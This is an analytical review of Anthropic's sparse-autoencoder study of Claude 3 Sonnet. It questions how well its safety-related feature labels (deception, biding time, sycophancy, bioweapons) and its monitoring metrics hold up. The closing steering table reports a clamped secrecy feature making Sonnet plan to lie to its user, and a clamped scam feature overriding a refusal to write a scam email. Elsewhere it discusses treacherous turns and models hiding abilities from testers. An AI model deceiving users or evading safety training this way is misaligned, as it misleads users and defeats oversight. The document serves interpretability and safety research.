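The six features in the appendix group "Representations of Self" include ones for objects that show desires, objects that lack sentience, incorporeal spirits, and the limitations of ChatGPT and other language models. None is specifically about Claude. The paper mentions, only as an example of a claim that researchers might make in future work, the idea that Claude identifies with fictional AIs, including violent ones to a slight degree.

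### Reading the examples against the labels

Several feature labels in the deception and power-seeking group are terms that AI safety researchers use when discussing AI systems, but most of the printed examples are about people.

The extracts for "Biding time / hiding strength" read like lines from films or historical dramas. One character has kept quiet for nearly ten years, another urges his companions to put up with a humiliation because their army is too weak, and a third has been waiting for "the perfect moment for revenge". Three of the five extracts contain some form of the phrase "bide your time", so the feature may partly track the idiom. The other two express the idea in different words, which suggests that the feature responds to more than the phrase. None of the extracts is about a model concealing its abilities from its developers, which is probably what an AI safety researcher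 would take "hiding strength" to mean.

In a "treacherous turn", an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong. The extracts for feature 34M/29589962 include a buyer of companies that uses a bait-and-switch, an online platform that brings in advertising once it is dominant, and a prosecutor who can break a promise after the defendant has confessed. As in a treacherous turn, someone behaves well until they no longer need to. The main text describes the feature as one for "coups and treacherous turns", but no coup or AI appears in the extracts.

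The extracts for "Influence / manipulation" include advice on staying on your boss's radar, the proverb that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach, and a suggestion to regain a bureau chief's favour by holding another house party. One extract, about becoming better at getting into people's heads, fits the word "manipulation", but the label "getting on someone's good side" would fit nearly all the extracts.

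Sycophancy in a language model usually means telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken claim. In the extracts for the sycophantic praise feature, characters flatter the Emperor Nero and assure a master that his wisdom is unquestionable, but none of them gives up a correct opinion to please someone else. The feature could still matter when a model flatters a user, but a model can also be sycophantic without praising the user.

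Other names fit their examples. The extracts for "Self-improving AI" are about machines that improve or reproduce themselves without human help, and those for "Sarcastic praise" are sarcastic. "Gender bias awareness" is a careful name, because the extracts discuss the gender balance of professions without insulting anyone.

When a feature's label doesn't match its extracts, the team has usually chosen the meaning that matters most for AI. That is reasonable if the feature is also active on the AI version of the concept, such as a model concealing an ability during a test. The extracts can't show whether it is, because they are the texts on which the feature is most active, and almost none of those printed for these features involve AI. A more neutral label, such as "going back on one's word", would have left the question open.

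### Differences between the main text and the appendix

The appendix provides a second description of many of the same features, and for some of them it changes the meaning or the group.

| Feature | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 34M/25499719 | Production of biological weapons | Discussion of the threat of biological weapons |
| 34M/19922975 | Empathy, or "yeah, me too"; under sycophancy | Empathy or relating to someone else's experience; under deception and social manipulation |
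| 34M/19415708 | Sarcastic praise; under sycophancy | Insincere or sarcastic praise; under bias and misinformation |
| 34M/29589962 | Coups and treacherous turns | People exposing their true goals after a triggering event |
| 34M/18151534 | Self-improving AI; with deception and power-seeking | Recursively self-improving AI; under dangers of AI |

The difference matters most for biological weapons. A developer who wants to stop a model from helping to build a weapon needs a feature that is active on instructions. A feature for discussion of the threat would be active on a government briefing or a newspaper article, so an alarm based on it would flag many harmless users. The extracts are about how attackers could change germs to cause more disease, why such weapons are hard to detect, and how many existing germs could serve as weapons. They read more like warnings than instructions, so the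 appendix description fits them better. Another appendix feature, 34M/16424715, is for engineering viruses to make them more transmissible or virulent, which sounds closer to production.

In the extracts for the "yeah, me too" feature, people tell each other that they drink too, or are also Jewish. Such a remark can be friendly, ingratiating or a con artist's lie, and readers usually cannot tell which from the extracts. Whether the feature counts as evidence about sycophancy, deception or ordinary kindness therefore depends on the group the team placed it in. The appendix has no sycophancy group and does not include the sycophantic praise feature.

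For AI safety researchers, "situational awareness" usually means a model's knowledge that it is a model, including whether it is currently undergoing a test. The five features in the appendix group of that name respond to:

- realising that a situation is different from what one expected
- spying on someone without their knowledge
- obtaining information by secret observation
- suddenly feeling uneasy
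- understanding a hidden or double meaning

All of these could describe a character in a thriller, and none concerns a model noticing that it is being tested. The list is a selection, so the dictionaries may contain such a feature that the team did not find or include. But anyone who reads only the group's heading would misunderstand what the team found.

### Why the top examples can mislead

Researchers had found problems with this kind of evidence several years before the Sonnet paper. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took neurons from the final layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and found the ten sentences that most activated each one.

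The sentences that most activated neuron 221 suggested a clear but different meaning in each of three datasets. In the Quora dataset, they were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the Wikipedia dataset, they described dated events, such as a stadium plan in 2006 and an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket.

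To see how common this was, the researchers took about 625,000 sentences from four datasets and showed two annotators sets of ten. Each set contained either a direction's top examples or randomly drawn sentences, and the annotators did not know which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activation space, and 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

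The result for random directions is the most worrying, because a random direction has no special role in the model. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain it partly by geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so its activation space contains many clusters. For any direction, some cluster lies farthest along it, and the top ten sentences tend to come from that cluster and resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the farthest cluster changes with the dataset. The researchers also attribute the illusion partly to annotators' mistakes, and they recommend testing a proposed meaning on several datasets.

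The BERT result does not carry over directly to Sonnet. Every sentence gives a BERT neuron some activation value, but an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so any activation is informative. The team also had some evidence that not every direction in Sonnet looks meaningful. For a few case studies, it built simple probes by subtracting Sonnet's average activity on the negative prompts from its average activity on the positive ones. It then looked at the texts that most activated each probe and could not interpret any of the directions from them. The team did not report the same test with random directions, which would have been the closest match to the BERT experiment.

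Using a more varied collection of texts also helps protect against the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of neurons that predict particular next words, used The Pile, which combines many smaller datasets. It reports that the top examples for each neuron came from at least two of those datasets, which makes a consistent pattern more meaningful. It also warns that the illusion could return if a neuron's highest activations occurred in only one kind of text. The "biding time" extracts look like such a case, since they all resemble lines of drama. The feature might also respond to military strategy or to a company waiting out a rival, but five lines of dialogue cannot show whether it does.

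Labels from language models can have the same problem. EleutherAI compared labels based only on a feature's top examples with labels based on examples from its whole activation range, mostly using SAEs trained on the small model GPT-2. The labels from the top examples were too narrow and did worse on weaker activations. For example, if a feature is active on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", a model that sees only examples with "don't" will write a label that leaves out "won't". According to EleutherAI, Anthropic's 2023 procedure used 49 examples from different parts of the range, which reduces this risk. If Claude wrote the appendix labels from a similar sample, they may be more accurate than the impression a reader gets from five top extracts.

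### When many features share one label

Even an accurate label may fit more than one feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, argues that this is common and that researchers have overlooked it. McCann asks whether a label distinguishes its feature from all the others, whereas most critics have asked whether it describes the feature correctly.

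McCann reanalysed 722 SAE features that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier study. The features came from two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. They had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared their label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

To measure how much the labels narrow things down, McCann uses information theory. If there are N features and n of them share a given label, the information that the labels carry about which feature is meant is

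log₂ N − Σ (n/N) log₂ n

where the sum runs over all the different labels. Take four features, three of them labelled "plural nouns" and one "verbs". Picking out one of four takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The remaining uncertainty is ¾ × log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits, so the labels supply only 0.81 of the 2 bits. In McCann's dataset, the labels supplied 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed. Someone who knew only a feature's label would on average still be choosing among about seven candidates.

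Two features that share a label and are active on the same texts receive the same automated interpretability score. McCann concludes that a high score shows that a label is true of a feature but not that it sets the feature apart from others. McCann proposes testing whether a label helps a model distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that activate a similar one, but the paper reports no results from this test.

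The size of the problem is uncertain. McCann analysed one set of human-written labels and only predicts that machine-written labels would be worse. Many of the labels concern grammatical number, which makes repetition more likely than in a broader sample. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from two models and 18 layers, and McCann accepts that some repetition may reflect a model representing one concept at several stages. Sonnet's features all come from one layer, which rules out that kind of repetition. The counts for the two models add up to 747, but the analysis has 722, and the one duplicate that McCann mentions does not explain the difference.

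McCann's measure counts only exact repeats, so it would find no collisions in Sonnet's appendix, where no two descriptions are worded identically. But some describe almost the same thing. One feature responds to engineering or modifying viruses to increase their transmissibility or virulence, and another, 34M/13801823, responds to artificially engineering or modifying viruses to be more transmissible or deadly. At least four features are about biological weapons in general, and several respond to AI that becomes uncontrollable and threatens humanity.

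Part of the overlap probably comes from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature of a smaller dictionary into several. A San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M one. Templeton and colleagues consider splitting a possible source of illusions, because some of their results might have changed if the SAE had grouped fine-grained concepts about AI or dishonesty differently. They had seen no evidence of this. Splitting also makes "the bioweapons feature" or "the deception feature" a misleading name for one entry in a large dictionary.

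### Features that human stories would produce anyway

The team says readers should expect such features in a model trained on so many stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots. For example, a model can better predict the next line of a revenge film if it represents a character who is waiting for the right moment. The team adds that people already knew models can behave in all these ways, especially when a user gets around their safety training with a "jailbreak" prompt. It thinks the existence of the features should not change anyone's opinion of how dangerous models are.

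The example texts support this reply, since one would expect a model that has read a great deal about people to have features that respond to courtiers, avengers and dishonest prosecutors. The reply also means that developers could not ensure that a model is safe just by checking that it lacks such features, because even a harmless model would need a "biding time" feature to follow the same film.

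Templeton and colleagues think it more useful to ask which features are active during jailbreaks, when a user asks about Claude's goals and values, and in models deliberately trained to behave deceptively in certain situations. They also ask which features must be active, or inactive, for Claude to give advice on making weapons of mass destruction.

Some features, such as the one for unsafe code, respond both to general discussion of a concept and to particular instances of it. "Scaling Monosemanticity" gives this as one reason for optimism. If it holds more widely, a dictionary trained on text that discusses safety concerns might catch real cases absent from that text. The paper shows a program with a vulnerability as an instance of unsafe code, but it contains no equivalent example for "biding time", which would be a model actually concealing an ability from its developers.

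## Tests of the labels: specificity, sensitivity and coverage

A reader can guess a feature's label from five extracts, but can't tell from them how well the label fits the many other texts that activate the feature, or how much of the concept the feature misses. A feature has low specificity if it often activates on texts without the concept, and low sensitivity if it often fails to activate on texts that contain it. Coverage is whether the dictionary has any feature for the concept.

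Templeton and colleagues scored specificity for four named features, none of them safety-relevant. They also made one basic check of sensitivity and estimated coverage for everyday subjects such as cities and chemical elements. They published no specificity score for "Biding time" or "Secrecy" because, they explained, abstract features are harder to assess with numbers. Anyone judging the safety labels has to rely on these easier cases, later work on sensitivity and a few manual tests.

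### Specificity

In 2023 the same team measured specificity on features for Arabic script and DNA sequences, which a program can recognise from the tokens alone. No list of tokens defines a subject such as neuroscience, so for Sonnet the team asked a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, to judge how well each label fitted the text. Opus used a four-point scale:

- 0: the feature has nothing to do with the text.
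- 1: it is only vaguely related to the text, or related to a part far from the marked words.
- 2: it is loosely related to the marked words, or related to the text near them.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the marked words.

The four features were for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, monuments and tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. The team chose them because their meanings were straightforward, and it warns that they are not representative of the dictionaries as a whole. Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each feature, drawn from the dictionaries' training text, and the team checked some of the ratings by hand.

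Opus rated the strongest activations of all four features as highly consistent with their labels, and its scores fell as activations got weaker. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is most active on references to the bridge and weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The transit feature is weakly active on assembly instructions that explain which holes to use for which parts.

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for weak activations. A feature's activation strength might reflect how confident the model is that the concept is present, or how close the text is to a central example of it. In either case the label is right and the feature has a graded meaning. Weak activations might also be noise, caused by overlap between directions or by flaws in the SAE. Or the label might be slightly wrong, in which case the weak activations are the best evidence of what the feature really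 means. The scores are compatible with all of these explanations.

### Whether weak activations matter

A 2024 forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, argues that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" gives readers a false sense of security, and compares it to calling water "the drowning liquid". The post, by someone who had trained SAEs with another team, concludes from the published graph of scores that the feature's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. It roughly estimates that the label fits only at strengths that make up less than 10% of activations.

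This is hard to notice on the public feature pages because the team sampled texts equally from evenly spaced bands of activation strength. With ten bands, the lowest would supply only a tenth of the sample even if it contained 90% of a feature's activations. The post suggests showing the share of activations in each band.

Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little, and they found that rounding small values down to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. They also argue that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, so high specificity there is encouraging.

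A commenter on the forum post partly agreed with this and proposed weighting each activation by its strength. Suppose a feature has 90 activations of strength 1 on unrelated text and 10 of strength 20 on the bridge. Only 10% of its activations fit the label, but they account for 200 of the 290 units of total activation strength, or 69%. The weighted figure is more useful for judging what the feature mostly contributes to the model's activity. The commenter also warned that the weak activations may still matter, because a model could represent deception through the weak activations of several features at once, none of them labelled "deception".

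The post describes a hypothetical developer who shuts down an AI whenever the code error feature becomes active too often. This developer would get too many false alarms, according to the post, because the feature is also active on things that are not errors. Raising the threshold would prevent many of the false alarms but miss some real errors.

Weak activations also matter more for safety-relevant features than for features about bridges. A developer would want to catch the subtler discrimination that can weakly activate the hate features, but a threshold high enough to make a label reliable may leave only the blatant cases.

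### Who checks the judge

Anthropic used Claude models both to write most of its appendix labels and to score how well labels fit. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, call this a self-referential loop, because the model that grades a label may share the blind spots of the model that wrote it and there is no correct answer to compare with. They built a tool that collects labels from three language models and scores from three metrics, and directs people to the features worth inspecting. Agreement between models doesn't prove that a label is correct, and Kim and colleagues accept that it may reflect shared biases. This is a bigger concern for "hiding strength", where the judge has to decide what counts, than for the Golden Gate Bridge, where anyone can see whether a text mentions it.

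People can also test a label by writing texts that distinguish it from other possible labels. Templeton and colleagues did this for the code error feature, 1M/1013764, which is in their unsafe code group. The feature was active on a short Python program that misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it isn't specific to Python. It was inactive when a person asking for directions wrote "turn rihgt", so it does not detect typos in general. It was active on a division by zero and on a function asked to repeat a message −1 times, so it isn't limited to typos in code.

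These tests support the label "code error" far better than a list of top examples could. A similar test of the "Biding time" feature would need a story about someone who waits patiently and hides nothing, and a report about a model that conceals an ability. The paper contains neither. Even for code, the tests cover only a few chosen programs, and the team suspects that Sonnet has many other features for other kinds of errors.

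### Features against neurons

The four hand-picked features are weak evidence about the millions of others, so the team also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus labelled each one and scored the labels by automated interpretability, and the features scored significantly higher on average. The team repeated the comparison with the 0–3 scale, using neurons from the layer just before the SAE, and the features were significantly more specific.

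This comparison with neurons is the paper's broadest evidence that labels on SAE features are meaningful, because the features were not chosen for being easy to interpret. However, neurons are an easy baseline to beat, since they tend to respond to several unrelated things. The result is also an average, so a sizeable minority of features could still have misleading labels.

The forum post also questions the team's claim that most features have no strongly correlated neuron. The team treated a correlation of 0.3 as small, but it seemed remarkably high to the post's author, who simulated random activity and could not get a maximum correlation above 0.02. Both descriptions are defensible, because a correlation of 0.3 is far more than chance would produce but means that one variable accounts for only 9% of the variance in the other. Features and neurons are related, as expected of two descriptions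 of the same network, but for most features the best-matching neuron would be a poor substitute.

### Sensitivity to the whole concept

Measuring sensitivity requires a fair sample of texts that contain the concept, including those on which the feature is inactive. Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble collecting such texts at scale without bias. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in six languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features in all six.

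The check is good evidence that the feature is not tied to English spelling. It is a very easy test of sensitivity, because an encyclopedia's opening sentence is about as central an example of a concept as exists. It also covers only one feature and one concept, which has a proper name.

In July 2024, three members of the team, Turner, Jermyn and Batson, published a harder test on the Transformer Circuits Thread. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rate from 0 to 10 how relevant each of the four concepts was. They kept the snippets rated 9 or 10 for a concept and counted a feature as detecting that concept if it was active on any token in the snippet. Different Claude models gave similar ratings, and human spot checks agreed with them.

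There were too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three features were inactive on most snippets about their own concept. The brain sciences feature did not activate on a passage about how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from growing, which the model had rated 10 out of 10. The transit feature did not activate on a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, nor the tourist attractions feature on a description of Angkor Wat.

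Turner and his co-authors then looked for more sensitive features. For tourist attractions, they found 1M/11480, which was active on every snippet rated 9 or more. It responds to descriptions of the history of such places, and the paper had not featured it. For brain sciences, the most sensitive feature seems to respond to experimental methods in studies of people, whether or not the study is about the brain. The most sensitive feature for transit was hard to interpret.

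*Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests that a family of features may together represent a broad topic. For example, a separate feature responds near the word "brain" in places where the brain sciences feature is often inactive. Not every clear instance could be explained this way, and the paper says that in the worst case the dictionaries don't capture the breadth of what Sonnet knows about important topics.

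This low sensitivity matters more for the safety features than the high specificity scores do. If the "brain sciences" feature is inactive on most clear passages about neuroscience, the "Secrecy" feature may well be inactive on most clear cases of secrecy. This inference rests on three features, but they had simple meanings and were the paper's showcase examples.

### Sensitivity to similar texts

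A feature can fail to activate on texts that fit its label because the label is too broad. The brain sciences feature, for example, may reliably detect a narrower subject that nobody has named. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this ambiguity by not using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activate it and asked the language model GPT-4.1-mini to write 10 similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the fraction of the new texts that activated it.

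They applied this to SAEs that Google had trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. In a dictionary of about a million features, 1,347 of those tested scored at least 0.9 for automated interpretability, meaning their labels predicted activations very well. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

To check whether the new texts that failed to activate a feature were poor imitations of its examples, people compared texts with the examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of these new texts as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real texts that activated the feature, so poor imitation does not explain the misses.

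Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, though their count is 82 out of 1,347, or 6%. The true share could be higher, because they excluded any feature with fewer than 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens and any that stopped being active on shortened versions of its own examples. In the largest dictionaries, these filters removed 79% of features. They would plausibly remove a feature for treacherous turns, because it is rare and depends on a long stretch of story.

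The Sonnet features did much worse because they were tested differently. Turner and his co-authors tested whether a feature responds to everything its label covers, while Tian and colleagues tested whether it responds to more texts of the kind it already responds to. Kim and colleagues separate failures in a similar way. They blame the label when it leaves out a pattern that the activating texts share, and the SAE when those texts have no common pattern or when two features divide one concept arbitrarily. Better labelling can fix the first fault, but fixing the second requires retraining the SAE. Either fault could cause a developer monitoring for deception to miss it.

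A feature that seems to be about flowers may be active on a description of one kind of flower but not another. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for August 2024 reports that the team could not tell in such cases whether the feature or its label was imprecise. In the team's test for this, Claude writes two sentences that differ only in one concept, such as "a person deceiving another person" or "desire to dominate", and then predicts from a feature's example texts which one will activate the feature. The published results compare kinds of SAE on a smaller model, so they don't include a score for Sonnet's deception features. The newer designs did better than the standard one, which the team had used on Sonnet.

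### Why larger dictionaries can miss more

Absorption is one known reason a feature can be inactive on text that fits its label. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Text about algebra is also about mathematics, but the sparsity penalty is larger when both features are active than when only one is. Training can therefore produce a mathematics feature that is inactive whenever the algebra feature is active. Similarly, a general deception feature might be inactive on the kinds of deception that have their own features, and its example texts would not reveal this.

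A larger dictionary has room for more specialised features, so it is likely to have more of these gaps. Tian and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of about a million. Larger dictionaries were consistently less sensitive across seven SAE designs. The standard design was the least sensitive on Gemma and among the least sensitive on Pythia, another small model. Most of the deception and power-seeking features in the Sonnet paper come from its 34M dictionary, about 30 times larger than the largest that Tian and colleagues tested. The trend suggests that these features are less sensitive than those in the 1M dictionary, but the extrapolation is too long to give an exact figure.

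Huang, Jiang and colleagues (*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, 2026) dispute that dictionary size itself lowers sensitivity. They studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each token, and measured how often a feature stays active when the text is paraphrased. On the small model GPT-2, sensitivity for rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585 as the dictionary and k grew together. When they varied the two separately, dictionary size made almost no difference, but raising k from 32 to 128 cut rare-feature sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497.

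Their explanation is that a larger k adds features that barely pass the cutoff for being active, so a small change in wording pushes some of them out. Features nearest the cutoff dropped out after 94.1% of rewordings, and those farthest above it after 0.6%. This somewhat supports Templeton and colleagues' emphasis on strong activations. The instability at larger k conflicts with Tian and colleagues' finding that, at a fixed dictionary size, SAEs with more active features were more sensitive. The studies used different texts and groups of features, which may explain the conflict.

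The SAEs for Sonnet have no fixed k, so the explanation does not apply to them directly. Huang and colleagues also count a feature as rare if it is active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, and they leave rarer features out of these averages. A typical feature in Sonnet's largest dictionary is active on far fewer tokens than that, so it would have been left out.

### What the numbers mean for an alarm

The two measures interact with how common the concept is. Suppose that a concept is present on 1 in 10,000 tokens, that a feature is active on 60% of those tokens, and that it is also active on 0.1% of all other tokens. These numbers are invented. In 10 million tokens the results would be:

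| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Concept absent | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |

The feature is active 10,599 times, and the concept is present 600 of those times, so about 6% of alarms are right. In general, if the concept has frequency p, the feature has sensitivity s, and false alarms occur on a share f of other tokens, the share of correct alarms is

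s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct alarms only to about 9%. To make half the alarms correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.006%, roughly a seventeenth of what it was. A higher threshold might achieve part of this reduction, but it would also miss more instances of the concept. If it lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.005% and sensitivity to 30%, it would give 300 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, and miss 700 instances.

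In medicine, specificity is the share of negative cases that a test correctly calls negative, which is 99.9% in this example. The Sonnet paper uses the word for the share of a feature's activations where the concept is present, which is 6% here. The paper's measure is more useful for judging whether an activation is correct, but it depends on how common the concept is in the text. If the concept were present on 1 in 100 tokens, about 86% of the same feature's activations would be correct. A score from web text therefore may not hold for conversations with an assistant, where scams or plots may be much more or less common.

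A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also high for a Sonnet feature. An average live feature in the 34M dictionary is active on fewer than 1 in 39,000 tokens, since fewer than 300 of the roughly 11.7 million live features are active per token. But the concepts that matter for safety may be rarer than in the example too. If the false-alarm rate and the concept's frequency were both 40 times lower, about 6% of alarms would still be correct.

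### Coverage

All these measures depend on the dictionary having a feature for the concept. To find out how often it does, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet short prompts that each named something, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description identified that thing specifically. For Feynman, "physicists of the mid-20th century" would be too general, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would make it just specific enough.

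Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. The team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in its largest dictionary. Sonnet evidently knows things that have no dedicated feature in the dictionary.

Scaling Monosemanticity tested 100 to 200 names each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared whether each name had a feature with how often it appears in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Common names nearly always had a feature, and rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live features. For the 34M dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. Finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore take about a billion live features. If 65%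 of features were dead, as in the 34M dictionary, the dictionary would need close to three billion features in total.

The safety-relevant features may respond mostly to people partly because a dictionary is more likely to have features for concepts that are common in the training data. Stories of revenge and betrayal are common, but accounts of an AI hiding an ability from its testers were presumably much rarer when Anthropic trained the dictionaries. Features for human scheming would then appear in a dictionary long before one for that specific behaviour. Anthropic tested this relationship only for concepts with one-word names, so applying it here is plausible but untested.

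Sonnet may represent a concept even if the dictionary has no single feature for it. As the team points out, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together pick out New York City. Similarly, Sonnet might represent a model's concealment of an ability through features for secrecy, tests and AI. A developer searching for a single feature would then find nothing and would have to monitor the combination. A commenter on the forum post suggested instead training the dictionary on many texts that contain the concept. When the commenter's team trained an SAE only on chess data, all its features were about chess.

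The post's author compared the safety lists in the paper's appendix to test whether an SAE reliably finds important features. For seven of 22 features from the 1M dictionary, the author found a related entry from the 34M dictionary, such as "Biological weapons, viruses, and bioweapons" for "Discussion of biological weapons / warfare". The other 15 had no match, including the features for phishing attacks, political revolution and spying on someone without their knowledge. The author concluded that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features, so whether a crucial one turns up might depend on the random starting point of training.

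Another commenter objected that the appendix is not exhaustive, and was 80% confident that they could match at least some of the 15 if they had access to the whole 34M dictionary. The author accepted that this was plausible. The objection greatly weakens the tally, which compares two selections of features rather than two full dictionaries. The 34M dictionary could contain a phishing feature that nobody put on the list. Matching is also a matter of judgement. The author found no partner for "Betrayal, double-crossing, and friends turning on each other", but the 34M feature that the main text calls "Treacherous turns" responds to people who go back on their word.

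Someone with both dictionaries could settle the question by matching each of the 22 directions to the closest ones in the larger dictionary and comparing the texts that activate them. Templeton and colleagues made such a comparison around the Golden Gate Bridge feature and found a group of earthquake features in the larger dictionaries with no counterpart in the 1M one. They did not report a comparison for the safety-relevant features, and outsiders do not have the dictionaries.

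## The steering experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues published no specificity or sensitivity scores for their safety-relevant features, so steering is their main evidence for those labels beyond the example texts. They fixed one feature at a chosen value while Sonnet responded to a prompt, then compared the output with Sonnet's default output.

### How clamping works

The team intervenes at Sonnet's middle layer, where it trained the SAEs. Clamping a feature takes four steps:

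1. Sonnet's earlier layers process the text as usual and produce a residual stream vector x for each token.
2. The SAE rebuilds x from its features. The difference between x and this reconstruction is the error, the part of the activity that the SAE does not capture.
3. The team replaces the activation of one feature in the reconstruction with the chosen value. The other features and the error stay as they were.
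4. The team adds the error back to the altered reconstruction, and Sonnet's later layers continue from the result.

Write x̂ for the reconstruction, aᵢ for the feature's activation on the token, uᵢ for its direction (a vector of length one), mᵢ for its highest activation in the SAE's training data, and k for the chosen multiple. Then

x = x̂ + error

x̂′ = x̂ + (k mᵢ − aᵢ) uᵢ

x′ = x̂′ + error = x + (k mᵢ − aᵢ) uᵢ

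The reconstruction cancels in the last line, so clamping adds one vector to the original activity. If a feature's highest activation is 30, clamping it to 10× means setting it to 300. This adds 300 times the feature's direction on a token where the feature was inactive, and 280 times on a token where its activation was 20. Every token ends up with the same value of the feature.

The team keeps the reconstruction error because the SAEs leave up to 35% of the variance in Sonnet's activity unexplained. If the later layers received only the reconstruction, the output might change for reasons unrelated to the clamped feature. When the error is included, clamping a feature to the value it already has returns exactly the original activity x, so any change in the output must come from changing that feature.

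The multiple k can also be negative, which pushes the model's activity in the direction opposite to the feature's. No text can give the feature a negative activation, because the encoder never produces a value below zero.

The team applies the clamp at every token, including those in the user's question, so Sonnet's later layers process both the question and the answer with the added vector present. Sonnet also generates each token from the text it has already written, so one odd sentence early in an answer can influence the rest. The printed outputs show only the combined result of these effects.

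### Values outside the normal range

The team found that interesting results typically required setting a feature to values outside the range it reaches on the SAE's training text. An example with invented numbers shows how large the added vector can be. Suppose Sonnet's activity has 10,000 numbers per token. The team scales the activity so that its average squared length equals this count, so a typical vector has a length of about 100. Suppose also that a feature's highest activation is 30, that the feature is inactive on the current token, and that its direction is at right angles to the token's activity.

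| Clamp | Length of the added vector | Relative to the original activity | Share of the new vector's squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 30 | 0.3 times | 8% |
| 5× | 150 | 1.5 times | 69% |
| 10× | 300 | 3 times | 90% |
| 20× | 600 | 6 times | 97% |
| 100× | 3,000 | 30 times | 99.9% |

In this example, a feature at its highest natural value changes the activity modestly. At 5× that value, the added direction is larger than everything Sonnet had computed about the token. The real proportions may be quite different, since Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size, but the published experiments use similar multiples.

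The team suspects that such large values are necessary because it changes only one feature at a time. When a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, Sonnet's features for San Francisco, famous landmarks and the word "bridge" are active along with the feature for the bridge itself. A single feature may have to be much stronger than usual to have the effect that the whole group normally has. This guess is reasonable, but the paper does not report the obvious test of raising several related features together by natural amounts.

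Setting a feature to an extreme value, such as 100 times its maximum activation in either direction, typically makes Sonnet produce nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. The useful strength differs from feature to feature, and the team typically tried multiples between −10 and 10. The multiples in the published examples therefore appear to be ones that worked after some trial and error. Results at a single multiple chosen in advance for all features would have been stronger evidence, because a researcher who tries many settings has more chances to see the expected behaviour.

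### What steering did to Sonnet's output

In the best-known experiment, Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature for the bridge was set to 10×. According to Anthropic, Sonnet normally answered the question "what is your physical form?" by saying that it was an AI model and had none. The steered model answered that its physical form was the bridge itself. It also brought up the bridge in reply to almost any question. When Willison asked the public demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

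The main safety-relevant experiments follow the same pattern. In the table, a dash marks a prompt or default output that the paper's text does not describe.

| Feature | Clamp | Prompt | Default output | Steered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code (1M/570621) | 5× | A short C program that copies a string | Reserves enough memory and frees it afterwards | Reserves one byte too few and never frees the memory |
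| Gender bias awareness (34M/24442848) | 5× | Complete "I asked the nurse a question, and" | Five completions, three with "she" and two with "he" | Only female pronouns, with a comment that nursing has historically been female-dominated |
| Hatred and slurs | 20× | – | – | Alternates between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| Sycophantic praise (1M/847723) | 5× | The user claims to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" | Explains that the saying is old and well known | Praises the user as "an unmatched genius" |
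| Secrecy or discreetness (1M/268551) | 5× | A task that Sonnet reasons about in a scratchpad | – | Plans to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Scam emails (34M/15460472) | 10× | Write an email asking someone to send the user money | Refuses, calling the request unethical and potentially illegal | Writes an urgent request for $1,000,000 |
| Dialogue speakers / assistants (1M/80091) | −2× | "Who are you?" | Describes itself as an AI that Anthropic created | "I am a person who is here to help you." |

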